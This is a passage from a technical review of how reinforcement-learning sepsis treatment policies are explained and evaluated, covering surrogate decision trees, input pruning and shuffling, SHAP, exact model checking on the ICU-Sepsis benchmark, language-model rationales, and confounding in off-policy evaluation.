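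*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) cites her to support the view that directly interpretable treatment policies are preferable to post-hoc explanations. The three main replies are that simple policies may perform worse, that they may not handle complex patient states, and that surrogates are useful for auditing policies that already exist.

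Most of the evidence for the reply about performance comes from outside medicine. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports rewards on simulated control tasks for neural networks and for trees distilled from them, with a maximum tree size of 1,024. At balancing a pole, the tree scored 488 out of 500 and the network scored 500. The tree scored 5,023 to the network's 8,898 on a simulated running animal, and 1,815 to 3,917 on a two-legged walker. On a spacecraft-landing task, one tree outscored its network, 233 to 149. The losses were largest where the policy had to coordinate several joints continuously, which is quite unlike a sepsis policy's task of choosing one of 25 dose pairs every four hours.

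The reply about complex states is mainly about the patient's history. A tree that tests only present measurements can't distinguish a rising lactate of 4 from a falling one. *POETREE* (2022) presents adaptive trees, which change as the patient's history accumulates. They predicted clinicians' decisions much better than fixed trees did, and the paper attributes the fixed trees' poor results to missing history. Clinicians in its survey still found the fixed tree easiest to understand and ranked the adaptive one second.

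Simple summaries of a patient's history may be enough, however. Matsson's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2025), compared ways of representing history in four clinical tasks, including sepsis. Interpretable models that used recent values and a few hand-made summaries performed about as well as black boxes. In Matsson and colleagues' sepsis data, a tree predicted clinicians' treatments with a score of 86.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while a recurrent neural network given the full history scored 88.1.

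Neither of these replies helps much when a tree's fidelity is 0.998. If a small tree already makes the network's decisions in 499 windows out of 500, the states are not too complex for a tree, and survival could differ greatly between the two policies only if the rare mismatches are unusually harmful or become common once a policy is in use. A more faithful surrogate therefore weakens the case for keeping the network. With a fidelity of 0.8, the network might still be much better than the surrogate, but the surrogate would explain the network's decisions poorly.

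The reply about auditing is stronger, because an auditor often can't choose the model. If a hospital has bought a system that uses a neural network, a regulator can fit a tree to the network's decisions, find a suspicious rule and test the network on patients to whom the rule applies. This can be useful even if the tree sometimes disagrees with the network. The argument doesn't apply to developers who are still designing a policy, because they can choose the model. They could use the network to train the tree and then deploy the tree, although they would need to evaluate the tree itself as a treatment policy.

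Researchers can also design the policy to be simple from the start. They have done this by limiting recommendations to situations where clinicians disagree, by choosing only among common treatments, and by searching for short formulas.

### Recommendations only where clinicians disagree

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for "decision regions", groups of similar patients whom clinicians treat differently. They used 15,653 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III with signs of hypotension (low blood pressure), divided into one-hour steps. The possible actions were no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors, and did not include doses.

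They first trained a measure of patient similarity, based on 123 variables, to reflect how physicians judge similarity. They then searched the hours in which mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg for clusters of similar patients in which at least two treatments had each been given to more than 10 patients. This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 decision regions. Finally, they built an MDP in which the policy makes a choice only when a patient enters a region and otherwise follows the clinicians' usual practice. With only 19 regions, policy iteration finds the best treatment for each without a neural network.

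Zhang and colleagues learned three policies, with rewards based on blood pressure, the predicted risk of death and actual survival. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated the policies' values at −0.44, −0.48 and −0.30, compared with −0.67 for current practice. The effective sample size, which measures how many patients' worth of information an estimate contains, was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The effective sample size is high because the policies usually match the clinicians' decisions and, when they differ, choose treatments that clinicians also use.

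All three policies fit in one chart next to current practice, and Zhang and colleagues reviewed the recommendations region by region. In region 2, patients had borderline blood pressure and otherwise unremarkable measurements. Clinicians tended to give them vasopressors, but two of the policies recommended no treatment, which Zhang and colleagues found reasonable. In region 6, patients had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressors and were on high levels of oxygen. The policies tended to recommend more of both treatments, although doctors may hold back fluid in such patients to keep it out of their lungs.

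The most troubling recommendations were for regions 17 and 18, where hypotension was most severe and two of the policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save some of these patients, and that the program therefore learned that treatment has little benefit. A system that followed this advice could withhold treatment from a patient whom doctors would have tried to save. In a neural network, the same recommendation might have gone unnoticed among thousands of others.

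During development, clinicians' feedback also led Zhang and colleagues to add variables and to focus on pressures below 65 mm Hg, and the estimated improvement of the survival-based policy over current practice grew from 0.15 to 0.37. The regions share one weakness with the AI Clinician's states, which is that each is a cluster a doctor has to interpret from average measurements. However, a doctor can examine all 19 regions in an afternoon, whereas the AI Clinician's 750 states would take weeks.

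### Choosing among common treatments

Researchers can test a new policy on old records only if it resembles what clinicians did, so in his thesis Matsson builds the policy from a readable model of the clinicians' decisions. He and his colleagues first fit a decision tree to the recorded treatments. Each leaf groups similar patients and shows how often clinicians gave each treatment. Under the simplest new policy, every patient in a leaf gets the most common treatment in that leaf.

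A less strict version allows the k most common treatments, in proportion to how often clinicians chose them:

π(a | s) = p(a | s)/Z, if a is among the k most common treatments in state s, and 0 otherwise,

where p(a | s) is the clinicians' frequency for treatment a and Z is the sum of the k highest frequencies. If clinicians gave three treatments to 50%, 30% and 20% of the patients in a leaf, the policy with k = 2 gives the first to 62.5% and the second to 37.5%. In practice a doctor would choose between them. Another version looks at the k most common treatments and picks the one with the best average outcome in the leaf.

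Matsson and colleagues tested this on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using up to 24 hours of data per patient and the same kind of dose grid and rewards as the AI Clinician. They repeated the analysis with 50 random splits of the data. The effective sample size in the table is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a patient's importance-sampling weight. It equals the number of patients when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight.

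| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' policy | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The random policy has the highest estimated value, but this estimate is unreliable because it depends on one or two patients who happened to survive. The deep Q-network's estimate has the same problem. This problem may also affect Lan and colleagues' claim that their penalty did not lower the policy's value. Their comparison means little if the baseline network's estimate relied on so few patients, and their abstracts give no effective sample sizes.

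The policy of the three most common treatments has a lower but far more reliable estimate. Across the 50 splits, the middle half of its values ran from 73.7 to 76.6, compared with 70.7 to 72.2 for the clinicians. The averages differ by 3.5 points, which corresponds to just under two percentage points of survival. The result for the single most common treatment is less clear, because the middle half of its values, 66.8 to 82.9, includes the clinicians' average.

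These figures also make the agreement of 0.906 look stranger. If the most common treatment had matched the clinicians in 90.6% of windows, and mismatches had been independent, about 55% of six-window courses would have matched in every window. The effective sample size would then probably have been many hundreds instead of 64. Lan and colleagues must have had more informative inputs, a coarser set of treatments, or patients who were easier to predict.

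The method did better in rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease for which patients may stay on one drug for years. Matsson and colleagues used registry data on 1,565 patients and eight groups of treatments. An ordinary tree mostly learned that patients continue their previous treatment, and it repeated the same rules in separate branches for each drug. They therefore used three trees: one for the first decision, one to predict whether a patient would later switch treatments, and one to predict the new treatment. This raised the prediction score from 92.0 to 94.9, but it made no real difference in sepsis, where doctors adjust doses continually.

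For arthritis, the reward was 10 minus the patient's score on a disease activity index. Always giving the most common treatment had an estimated value of 0.7, compared with −1.1 under current practice, which corresponds to a disease score about 1.8 points lower on average. The effective sample size for this estimate was 406, while no policy learned by reinforcement learning had an effective sample size above 7.3.

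A policy that copies the majority of doctors may do better than the doctors themselves because unusual treatments are sometimes mistakes, which the policy removes. Alternatively, doctors may give unusual treatments to patients who are sicker in ways the tree doesn't record, in which case the policy would only appear better. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that such unrecorded differences could be present, and warn that the version guided by outcomes is especially vulnerable to them. Any policy of this kind also excludes treatments that clinicians seldom use, so it can't be used to find rare treatments that work better.

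### Short formulas in a simulator

Pettit and colleagues reduced a neural-network policy for simulated sepsis to two formulas and a few constant doses, and mortality rose from 10.3% to 29.0%. This is the largest loss from simplification among the clinical examples, but a simple policy may not have to perform this much worse. Mortality rose to 37.0% after the first step, in which they fixed some of the doses. They seem to have applied their limit of a 5% loss in performance to each drug separately, and changes that each do little harm can do a lot together. The later steps simplified the policy further and lowered mortality, so a search that tested combinations of drugs from the start might have found a better simple policy.

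The formulas set the doses of hypothetical drugs that strengthen or weaken the effects of two signaling molecules, TNF and interleukin-8 (IL8). A dose of 1 strengthens the effect as much as possible and −1 weakens it as much as possible:

dose for TNF = sin(IL8) − sin(sIL1r)

dose for IL8 = cos(IL8 − IL1),

where the names on the right stand for the measured levels of the molecules. In addition, the policy always strengthens two other molecules, PAF and sIL1r, and always weakens IL10. Sines and cosines look strange in a prescription, but Pettit and colleagues note that the levels never vary enough for the doses to rise and fall in waves. A short polynomial could replace the cosine with no loss of performance.

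The paper gives the IL8 formula a clinical interpretation. IL8 recruits inflammatory cells to damaged tissue, and IL1 spreads the inflammation. According to the paper, when the two levels diverge, inflammation is spreading faster than the immune system can contain it, and the policy responds by reducing the dose for IL8. But this explanation covers differences between 0 and about 0.5, where the cosine only falls from 1 to 0.88. The dose stays near its maximum, so a constant dose of 1 might work almost as well.

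Pettit and colleagues could test this in the simulator by replacing the formula with a constant and measuring mortality. If mortality stayed at 29%, the explanation about diverging molecules would describe a feature of the formula that does not affect patients' survival.

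## Explanations without a surrogate: removing inputs, permuting them and generating rationales

Researchers can also test a neural network policy directly by removing one of its inputs, or shuffling that input's values between patients, and counting how many treatment decisions change. This requires no surrogate, so there is no imitation error. Other researchers have had a language model write a reason for each recommendation, in one case without giving it any information about how the policy reached the decision.

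### Removing and shuffling inputs

Feature pruning removes an input from a network by setting all its weights in the first layer to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Each unit in that layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a unit computes 0.8 × lactate − 1.2 × pressure, with both measurements standardized so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For a patient with a lactate of 1.5 and a pressure of −0.5, the unit's value is 1.8. After lactate is pruned, the value is 0.6, the same as if the patient's lactate were average.

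Pruning an input therefore has the same effect as setting it to zero for every patient, and what zero means depends on the units. The invented policy gives a vasopressor if mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg or lactate is above 4 mmol/L. If a network followed this rule using standardized inputs, pruning pressure would set it to the average of the ten example windows, 69.1 mm Hg, and the three patients with low pressure would lose their vasopressor. If the network took pressure in mm Hg, pruning would set every pressure to 0, and the six patients who had gone without a vasopressor would all get one.

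Komorowski calculated permutation importance for random forests that imitated the AI Clinician. A researcher can also calculate it for the policy itself by shuffling an input's values and counting how many of the policy's decisions change.

| Test | Decisions changed by pressure, out of 10 | Decisions changed by lactate, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, standardized inputs | 3 | 1 |
| Pruning, inputs in clinical units | 6 | 1 |
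| Shuffling, on average | 3.9 | 1.5 |

Shuffling can also explain a single decision. The researcher replaces one of a patient's inputs with each of the other patients' values in turn, keeping the rest unchanged. The fourth patient in the example has a pressure of 70 and a lactate of 5. Substituting any of the other nine patients' lactates would change this patient's treatment, but substituting any of their pressures would not. Lactate therefore ranks first for this patient, although pressure ranks first overall.

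SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single output among all the inputs. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* writes the output as φ₀ + Σφᵢ, where φ₀ is the average output for a background set of patients and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. The contribution is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep the patient's values and the rest come from background patients. This amounts to revealing the patient's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when input i appears.

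For the fourth patient, let the output be 1 for a vasopressor and 0 for none, with the ten windows as background. The average output is 0.4. Revealing only the pressure of 70 lowers it to 0.1, because just one of the ten lactates is above 4. Revealing only the lactate raises it to 1, and it stays at 1 when both are known. Pressure contributes (−0.3 + 0)/2 = −0.15 and lactate (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75, and adding these to the average of 0.4 gives 1. SHAP shows that the pressure counted against the vasopressor and the lactate for it, while shuffling doesn't show direction. With 47 inputs there are about 141 trillion sets of inputs, so programs usually estimate the contributions instead of calculating every term.

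*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* trained a policy for giving steroids on data from 3,070 patients and used SHAP to compare it with clinicians' decisions. Gender, heart rate, systolic pressure and respiratory rate were influential in both. The study treats these results as a description of the policy, not as evidence about the drug's effects. The gender result most needs follow-up, since it may mean that the policy copied a habit of the clinicians from the records.

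Like LIME, all these methods can run the policy on patients who could not exist. For example, pruning can set the mean arterial pressure of a patient in shock to an average value while leaving the systolic pressure very low. The network was never trained on such patients, so its outputs for them may reveal little about how it makes decisions for real ones. A surrogate tested on recorded windows avoids this problem but introduces imitation error.

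An explanation can have both problems at once. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains random forests to predict a learned policy's doses and then shuffles the forests' inputs. The forests may imitate the policy badly, and the shuffling may produce some combinations of values that no patient could have.

### Checking a sepsis network exactly

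In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Dennis Gross applied pruning and shuffling directly to a sepsis network. The study used ICU-Sepsis, a simulated treatment problem that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. Its states and actions follow the AI Clinician's design. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, without discounting, so a policy's value is the probability of survival.

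ICU-Sepsis has 713 patient clusters and three states that mark the end of an episode. Gross added a starting state that sends simulated patients to the clusters in the proportions seen at admission, bringing the total to 717 states. The network receives the average value of each of 47 variables in the patient's current cluster.

When a policy picks a treatment that the records show fewer than 20 times in a given state, the benchmark by Choudhary and colleagues substitutes the average result of the treatments that clinicians used often enough in that state. They intend the benchmark for comparing algorithms and warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

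Gross began with an optimal policy calculated by Storm, a model checker (a program that computes exact probabilities in models of this kind). A network with four layers of 512 units learned to copy this policy and then trained further over 25,000 simulated episodes. During this training, whenever the network chose a suboptimal treatment, a "shield" replaced it with a randomly chosen optimal one.

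Once training ends, the network always chooses the same treatment in a given state. This turns the Markov decision process into a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choices left to make. The probability of survival from state s is then

P(s) = Σ T(s′, s, π(s)) × P(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states, P is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and T is the transition probability under the network's treatment π(s). Storm solves these equations for all the states together, so the result has no sampling error and doesn't depend on importance sampling. It is exact for the benchmark, though the benchmark's own probabilities are estimates from hospital records.

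| Quantity | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 0.8751 |
| Survival under the worst possible policy | 0.633 |
| Survival under the trained network | 0.8751 |
| Network: patient survives without ever getting either drug | 0.216 |
| Network: patient gets the highest fluid dose without a vasopressor at some point | 0.541 |
| Network: patient gets the highest dose of both drugs at some point | 0.103 |
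| Any policy: patient enters a low-pressure state | at least 0.527 |

The network performs as well as any policy can. It recommends no treatment in 32.4% of states and the highest fluid dose without a vasopressor in another 20.4%.

Gross then tested which inputs the network's choices depend on. Pruning a variable called input_4hourly, which the paper describes as the fluid given in the previous four-hour window, lowered survival more than pruning any other input. Shuffling ranked the same variable first in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the network may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organ function. Such a policy could fail where past doses and the patient's condition are less closely linked than in the benchmark, and no one could predict that failure from its perfect survival score.

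### Does the network just continue earlier doses?

The tests show that this network is sensitive to the fluid variable. They don't show that it continues earlier doses, because neither test measures whether more past fluid raises or lowers the recommended dose. A network that gave fluid only to patients who had just gone without it could produce the same ranking. Using the amount of fluid already given is also not wrong in itself, since the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines recommend moving on to vasopressors when blood pressure stays low after the first fluids.

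The network's training also makes the interpretation less likely. Storm identifies each state only by a number, so it calculated the original doses from the transition probabilities without using any patient's fluid dose, lactate or blood pressure. The trained network matches the best possible survival to four decimal places, so its choices must be optimal, or extremely close to it, in the states that affect survival. The network may use the fluid variable mainly to identify the patient's state.

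The benchmark could still favor continuing the recorded dose. In the AI Clinician's data, the patient's state includes the fluid given in the same window as the treatment decision. If ICU-Sepsis kept this arrangement, a cluster with an average of 1,000 mL would consist mostly of windows in which clinicians gave the highest fluid dose. Few other treatments would pass the threshold of 20 uses, so even an optimal policy would have to recommend high doses there. Gross's observation would then be largely correct, but the fault would come from how the states were built, and another network trained on the same benchmark would share it.

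If only one treatment passes the threshold in a given state, the benchmark gives all 25 treatments the same result, so the network's choice there has no effect. A switch between two of these treatments still counts as a changed decision under shuffling, but it doesn't affect the pruning results, which Gross measured by survival.

However, survival in ICU-Sepsis depends only weakly on the policy. Choudhary and colleagues found that choosing doses at random gives a survival rate of 0.78, the same as the clinicians' policy, because the benchmark replaces rare treatments with the average of common ones. Even if pruning an input made the network's choices random, survival would fall by only about ten percentage points.

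As with the random forests, testing one input at a time underrates correlated variables, which here carry most of the information about the patient's condition. For example, a network might give a weight of 1 to recent fluid and 0.5 each to systolic, mean and diastolic pressure, all standardized. Testing each input alone ranks fluid first. But the three pressures rise and fall together, so their combined weight is 1.5, and blood pressure affects the decision more than fluid does. ICU-Sepsis has many such groups, including several blood tests that worsen together in shock.

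Clustering adds to the disadvantage. The network's inputs are cluster averages rather than individual patients' values, and averaging removes most of the variation in any variable that the clusters don't separate well. Suppose that fluid and lactate each have a standard deviation of 1 across patients, but 20% of fluid's variance and 80% of lactate's lies within clusters. The standard deviation of the cluster averages is then 0.89 for fluid and 0.45 for lactate, so shuffling fluid changes the network's input about twice as much, even if the network gives both variables the same weight. This may well be happening here, since the current fluid dose influenced the AI Clinician's clusters more than lactate did in Komorowski's test.

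The units also affect the pruning result. Choudhary and colleagues publish the cluster averages in normalized form. If zero is close to the average for every variable, pruning is reasonably fair. But if a variable has a skewed distribution, such as a dose that is often zero, hardly any patients may have a value near the average.

The 93.4% figure counts every state equally, however few patients reach it. If patients spent 30% of their time in the remaining 6.6% of states, fluid would rank first in only 70% of decisions. Gross also reports a probability of 1.0 that patients reach a state where fluid ranks first, but this condition is very easy to meet. Episodes under the optimal policy last 11 steps on average, and even if fluid ranked first in a random half of the states, a patient would have about a 99.95% chance of meeting at least one of them in 11 steps. The expected share of steps spent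 in states where fluid ranks first would be more informative, and a model checker can compute it exactly.

Finally, the result comes from a single network. Its four layers of 512 units have roughly 800,000 weights, far more than it needs to memorize the right treatment for 717 states. Many settings of the weights would give the same treatments, so training from another random start could produce a network that uses different variables to distinguish the states.

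### Tests that would settle the question

Before any retraining, a researcher should use the table of cluster averages in ICU-Sepsis to compare each cluster's fluid value with the fluid level that the network recommends. If the network continues past doses, the two should rise together. The researcher should then repeat the comparison with Storm's policy. If the pattern is just as strong there, it comes from the benchmark, because Storm had no access to the fluid variable.

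The next test is to change only the fluid variable, in small steps, and record the recommended dose. A rising dose would support Gross's interpretation, while a falling one would mean the network compensates for earlier fluid. Shuffling groups of inputs together would deal with the correlations. If shuffling all the vital signs and blood tests changed more of the network's decisions than shuffling all the treatment variables, its decisions would almost certainly depend on the patient's condition. The values in the shuffled group would also come from one cluster, which would at least keep the mean pressure below the systolic.

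Retraining without the fluid variable seems the most obvious test, and retraining on a subset of the variables has a precedent. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that a policy trained only on cardiorespiratory variables performed better than one trained on the full set. Its comparison policy, trained on the six least informative variables, did worse by every measure.

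In ICU-Sepsis, though, a retrained network would almost certainly reach 0.8751 again, because 46 averages are enough to tell 713 clusters apart. That would show that the fluid variable is unnecessary, but not that the original network's use of it was harmless. A stricter test would train networks with and without the variable, using several random starts for each, and compare them on clusters held out of training. If the networks without it chose better doses for those clusters, Gross's concern about generalization would be justified.

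Researchers with access to MIMIC-III could run the original network on individual windows instead of cluster averages. Two patients in the same cluster can have received similar amounts of fluid but have quite different lactates. If the network almost always gave such patients the same recommendation, while small differences in fluid changed it, that would be the best evidence that the network follows the dose. The test would also avoid the impossible windows that shuffling creates, because every window would come from a real patient.

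### Rationales from a language model

A sentence is much easier to read at the bedside than a ranking of 47 inputs. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends fluids, vasopressors, both or no treatment, and adds a written reason. The system uses the patient's state and the chosen treatment to search a collection of expert-selected texts on sepsis. A language model then receives the state, the treatment and the retrieved passages, and explains the clinical reasoning for the treatment.

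One of the two published examples gives persistent low blood pressure and a raised lactate as reasons for a vasopressor, and the other gives stable vital signs and a normal lactate as reasons for no treatment. Kumar and colleagues call the rationales clinically sound, but they do not report testing whether the stated reasons determined the treatment.

The language model has no access to those reasons because its prompt contains none of the policy's Q-values or internal weights. One policy might give a vasopressor because blood pressure is below 65, and another because the patient was already on one. Both would choose a vasopressor for a patient who is on norepinephrine and has a pressure of 60, so the language model would get the same prompt in each case and have no basis for writing different reasons.

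The treatment may not even come from the reinforcement learning policy. Kumar and colleagues combine it with two other models that predict treatment, and if either predicts fluids or a vasopressor with enough confidence, its choice overrides the policy's. Fluids may then be recommended because clinicians usually gave them to similar patients, but the prompt as described doesn't indicate which model made the choice.

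Kumar and colleagues' data suggest that a rationale could omit variables that influence the recommendation. They trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the treatment from the patient's state. Oxygen saturation and platelets had the highest importance scores, 911 and 732, followed by mean arterial pressure at 240. Ethnicity scored 117, more than systolic pressure, while a column of random numbers scored 0.93. Lactate is not among the eight leading variables they list, although both sample rationales mention it. XGBoost is also one of the models that can override the policy, so ethnicity could affect the final recommendation, but a language model asked for clinical reasons is unlikely to say so.

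The wording may also change from one run to the next. Kumar and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 4.7, which is extremely high if it isn't a misprint. A word that is 110 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 would be only about 2.7 times as likely at 4.7. A doctor who asked twice about the same patient could easily get different reasons.

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method gives the language model more information by adding the path through a tree distilled from the agent's policy to its prompt. The language model can then base its explanation on tests that predict what this particular agent does. But the tree is a surrogate and makes imitation errors, and building it with DAgger limits the method's use in sepsis.

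Their experiment included the same situation as with the two vasopressor policies. In a simulated rescue, an engineer can either clear rubble as soon as it finds any or explore every room before clearing anything, and in some states both strategies move it east. The test covered 20 such cases in which the agent was actually exploring, ten with the engineer and ten with a medic that treats victims. GPT-4's explanations gave the right strategy in 90% of these cases when the prompt contained the tree path and in none without it, even when the prompt included examples of the agent's behavior.

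GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents would do what seemed sensible, which was to clear rubble and treat victims immediately. A language model with no information about a sepsis policy will probably make a similar assumption and describe a doctor who follows the guidelines. Its rationale will then be most misleading for a policy that selects treatments for strange reasons, the kind developers most need to find.

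In the same 20 cases, explanations based on the path identified the agent's specific goal only 35% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move, these explanations made their predictions more accurate, but the participants could not reliably spot false statements in them. Some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy and still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

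### Swapping the action

An easy way to test a system like Kumar and colleagues' is to change the treatment while keeping the patient's data the same. For example, if the policy recommends a vasopressor, the researcher tells the program that the policy recommended no treatment, then lets the program search the literature and write a rationale as usual. The test has to include the search because the query names the treatment and may return passages that favor it.

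The swapped treatments should include some that are plainly wrong for the patient, since doctors can reasonably disagree about fluids and vasopressors in many cases. Clinicians who don't know which treatments were swapped could rate how convincing each rationale is, and the researcher could count how often the language model generates an objection instead. If its rationales for plainly wrong treatments are as convincing as those for the real ones, they are no evidence that a recommendation is sensible. If it regularly generates objections to the wrong treatments, hospitals might use it as a second opinion based on the literature, but a supportive rationale would still not show why the policy chose the treatment.

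When the prompt includes a tree path, the swap instead tests whether the language model uses that path. Suppose the path shows that patients with a blood pressure below 65 get a vasopressor, and the researcher changes the stated treatment to none. A model that uses the path should point out the contradiction. If it gives a reason for withholding the drug, its other explanations may not depend on the path either.

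## Why a faithful explanation does not show that the treatment is right

A surrogate that matches a policy in every window shows what the policy does, but not why training produced it or whether patients would do better under it. A tree can be easy to read and describe the policy accurately even if following that policy would harm patients.

### How training can produce a harmful rule

Suppose a tree contains the line "withhold vasopressors when organ failure is severe", and the policy really does this. Imagine 200 patients with severe organ failure whose recorded measurements look alike. Half of them are deteriorating fast. Doctors can see this at the bedside, but it isn't in the record. Vasopressors lower mortality by ten percentage points in both groups, and doctors give them to 90 of the 100 deteriorating patients and 20 of the 100 stable ones.

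| Treatment | Deaths, deteriorating | Deaths, stable | Deaths, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 110 (73%) |
| No vasopressor | 9 of 10 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 49 of 90 (54%) |

The program can learn only from the last column. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, giving the drug has a Q-value of about −45 and withholding it about −9, so the policy withholds it. This comparison is confounded because the severity of the illness affected both the treatment and the outcome. The rule to withhold the drug is wrong, even though the surrogate reproduces it with a fidelity of 1.

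Off-policy evaluation doesn't detect the error, because it relies on the same records. It would estimate mortality at 54% under the policy, compared with 64.5% under the doctors. If a hospital withheld the drug from all 200 patients, 70% of them would die.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) report a very similar rule. The policies they learned from MIMIC-III tended to recommend minimal treatment for sepsis patients with very high SOFA scores. They attribute this to a lack of data. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the policies recommended something doctors had rarely or never tried over treatments with known bad results.

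The tree would contain the same line if the policy had learned the rule for another reason. The policy might have copied doctors who were withdrawing treatment from dying patients, which is the "toxic mimicry" that Ren and Liao describe. Or vasopressors might really do more harm than good in some of these patients.

A policy can also learn odd rules because of the treatments it is given to choose from. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to intubate patients, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The program had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could offer. The excess disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A surrogate of the original policy would have listed the measurements that led to intubation, but it would not have shown that other treatments were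 missing.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) suggest asking of any such study whether the program had all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients the results actually depend on, and whether the policy will behave as intended in use. No calculation can prove that the records contain every confounder, so clinicians have to judge what is missing. Sequences of decisions make this harder, because an unrecorded difference can affect treatment in every window.

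Even recorded information can get lost when a program summarizes it. In the 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starts. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, the match fell to 14%. A policy may therefore recommend a certain dose partly because of the clustering's random start.

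### Rare treatments and small samples

Policies also tend to recommend treatments that did well by luck. Suppose that in some state every treatment gives patients a 50% chance of survival, and that doctors gave each of ten unusual treatments to only five patients. For any one treatment, the probability that at least four of the five patients survive is about 19%, but the probability that this happens for at least one of the ten treatments is about 87%. The program will then estimate that treatment's survival rate at 80% or more and recommend it.

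Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, limited this risk by excluding rare actions. In their reply to critics, they stress that in most states clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But the training data contain at most about 410 windows per state on average, and 5% of that is about 20 windows, which is not many for estimating a difference in survival 90 days later.

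Importance sampling further reduces the number of usable records. If clinicians choose the policy's treatment in 80% of windows, independently each time, only 1.8% of full 18-window records match the policy throughout. Each matching record then represents about 55 patients, so one extra death can change the estimate noticeably.

Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 test set contained 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the learned policy's treatment throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for the whole test set, because short records are easier to match. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of six windows. The estimates of the learned policy's value are therefore based mostly on short stays, although the policy is meant to guide long and difficult ones.

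They compared several estimators on the same data, using a reward scale from −100 to +100:

- **Unweighted importance sampling** gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range.
- **A model of the patients' course** gave values around 70, although with the discount factor they used, about 50 would already mean that nobody died.
- **A weighted method that also used the model** put the learned policy ahead of the clinicians.
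- **A weighted method without the model** no longer showed a clear lead for the learned policy, and seemed to favor never treating anyone.

The last result comes from selection. Only patients who received neither drug match a no-treatment policy, and these patients were less ill to begin with.

Some studies avoid these estimators and plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality is often lowest where the two doses match, and the resulting U-shaped curve looks like support for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Both produced U-shaped curves, which for vasopressors were indistinguishable from the learned policy's. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the dose whatever the policy recommends.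 Most of the dose bands also lie so close to zero that the three policies hardly differ on the scale of the plot.

The AI Clinician article includes plots of this kind. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in them, which is that a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as having matched the policy.

### An attempt to reproduce the AI Clinician

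Jeter and colleagues criticized the random forests and were also troubled by a figure in the original article, in which a policy of giving no drugs outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 models. To investigate, they built their own version of the AI Clinician from MIMIC-III.

Their version differed from the original in important ways. They used 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, because they wanted patients who clearly needed treatment. The original also included patients who had received neither. They divided the records into one-hour instead of four-hour windows, since vasopressors work almost immediately. About 40% of their patients died, compared with 22.5% in the original data.

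Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a mortality of about 30%, while the clinicians' value was roughly 15 to 20. Jeter and colleagues then checked what a policy of this kind recommended for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg for much of the time, and the policy recommended no treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that nobody can draw conclusions about the AI Clinician from one patient and a different model. They also objected to studying only patients who received both drugs, because this leaves out the patients whom doctors decided not to treat, and whether to start a drug at all is one of the hardest decisions in sepsis. These objections are fair. The experiment shows only that a similar method can give alarming advice and still score well, not that the AI Clinician would have left this patient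 untreated.

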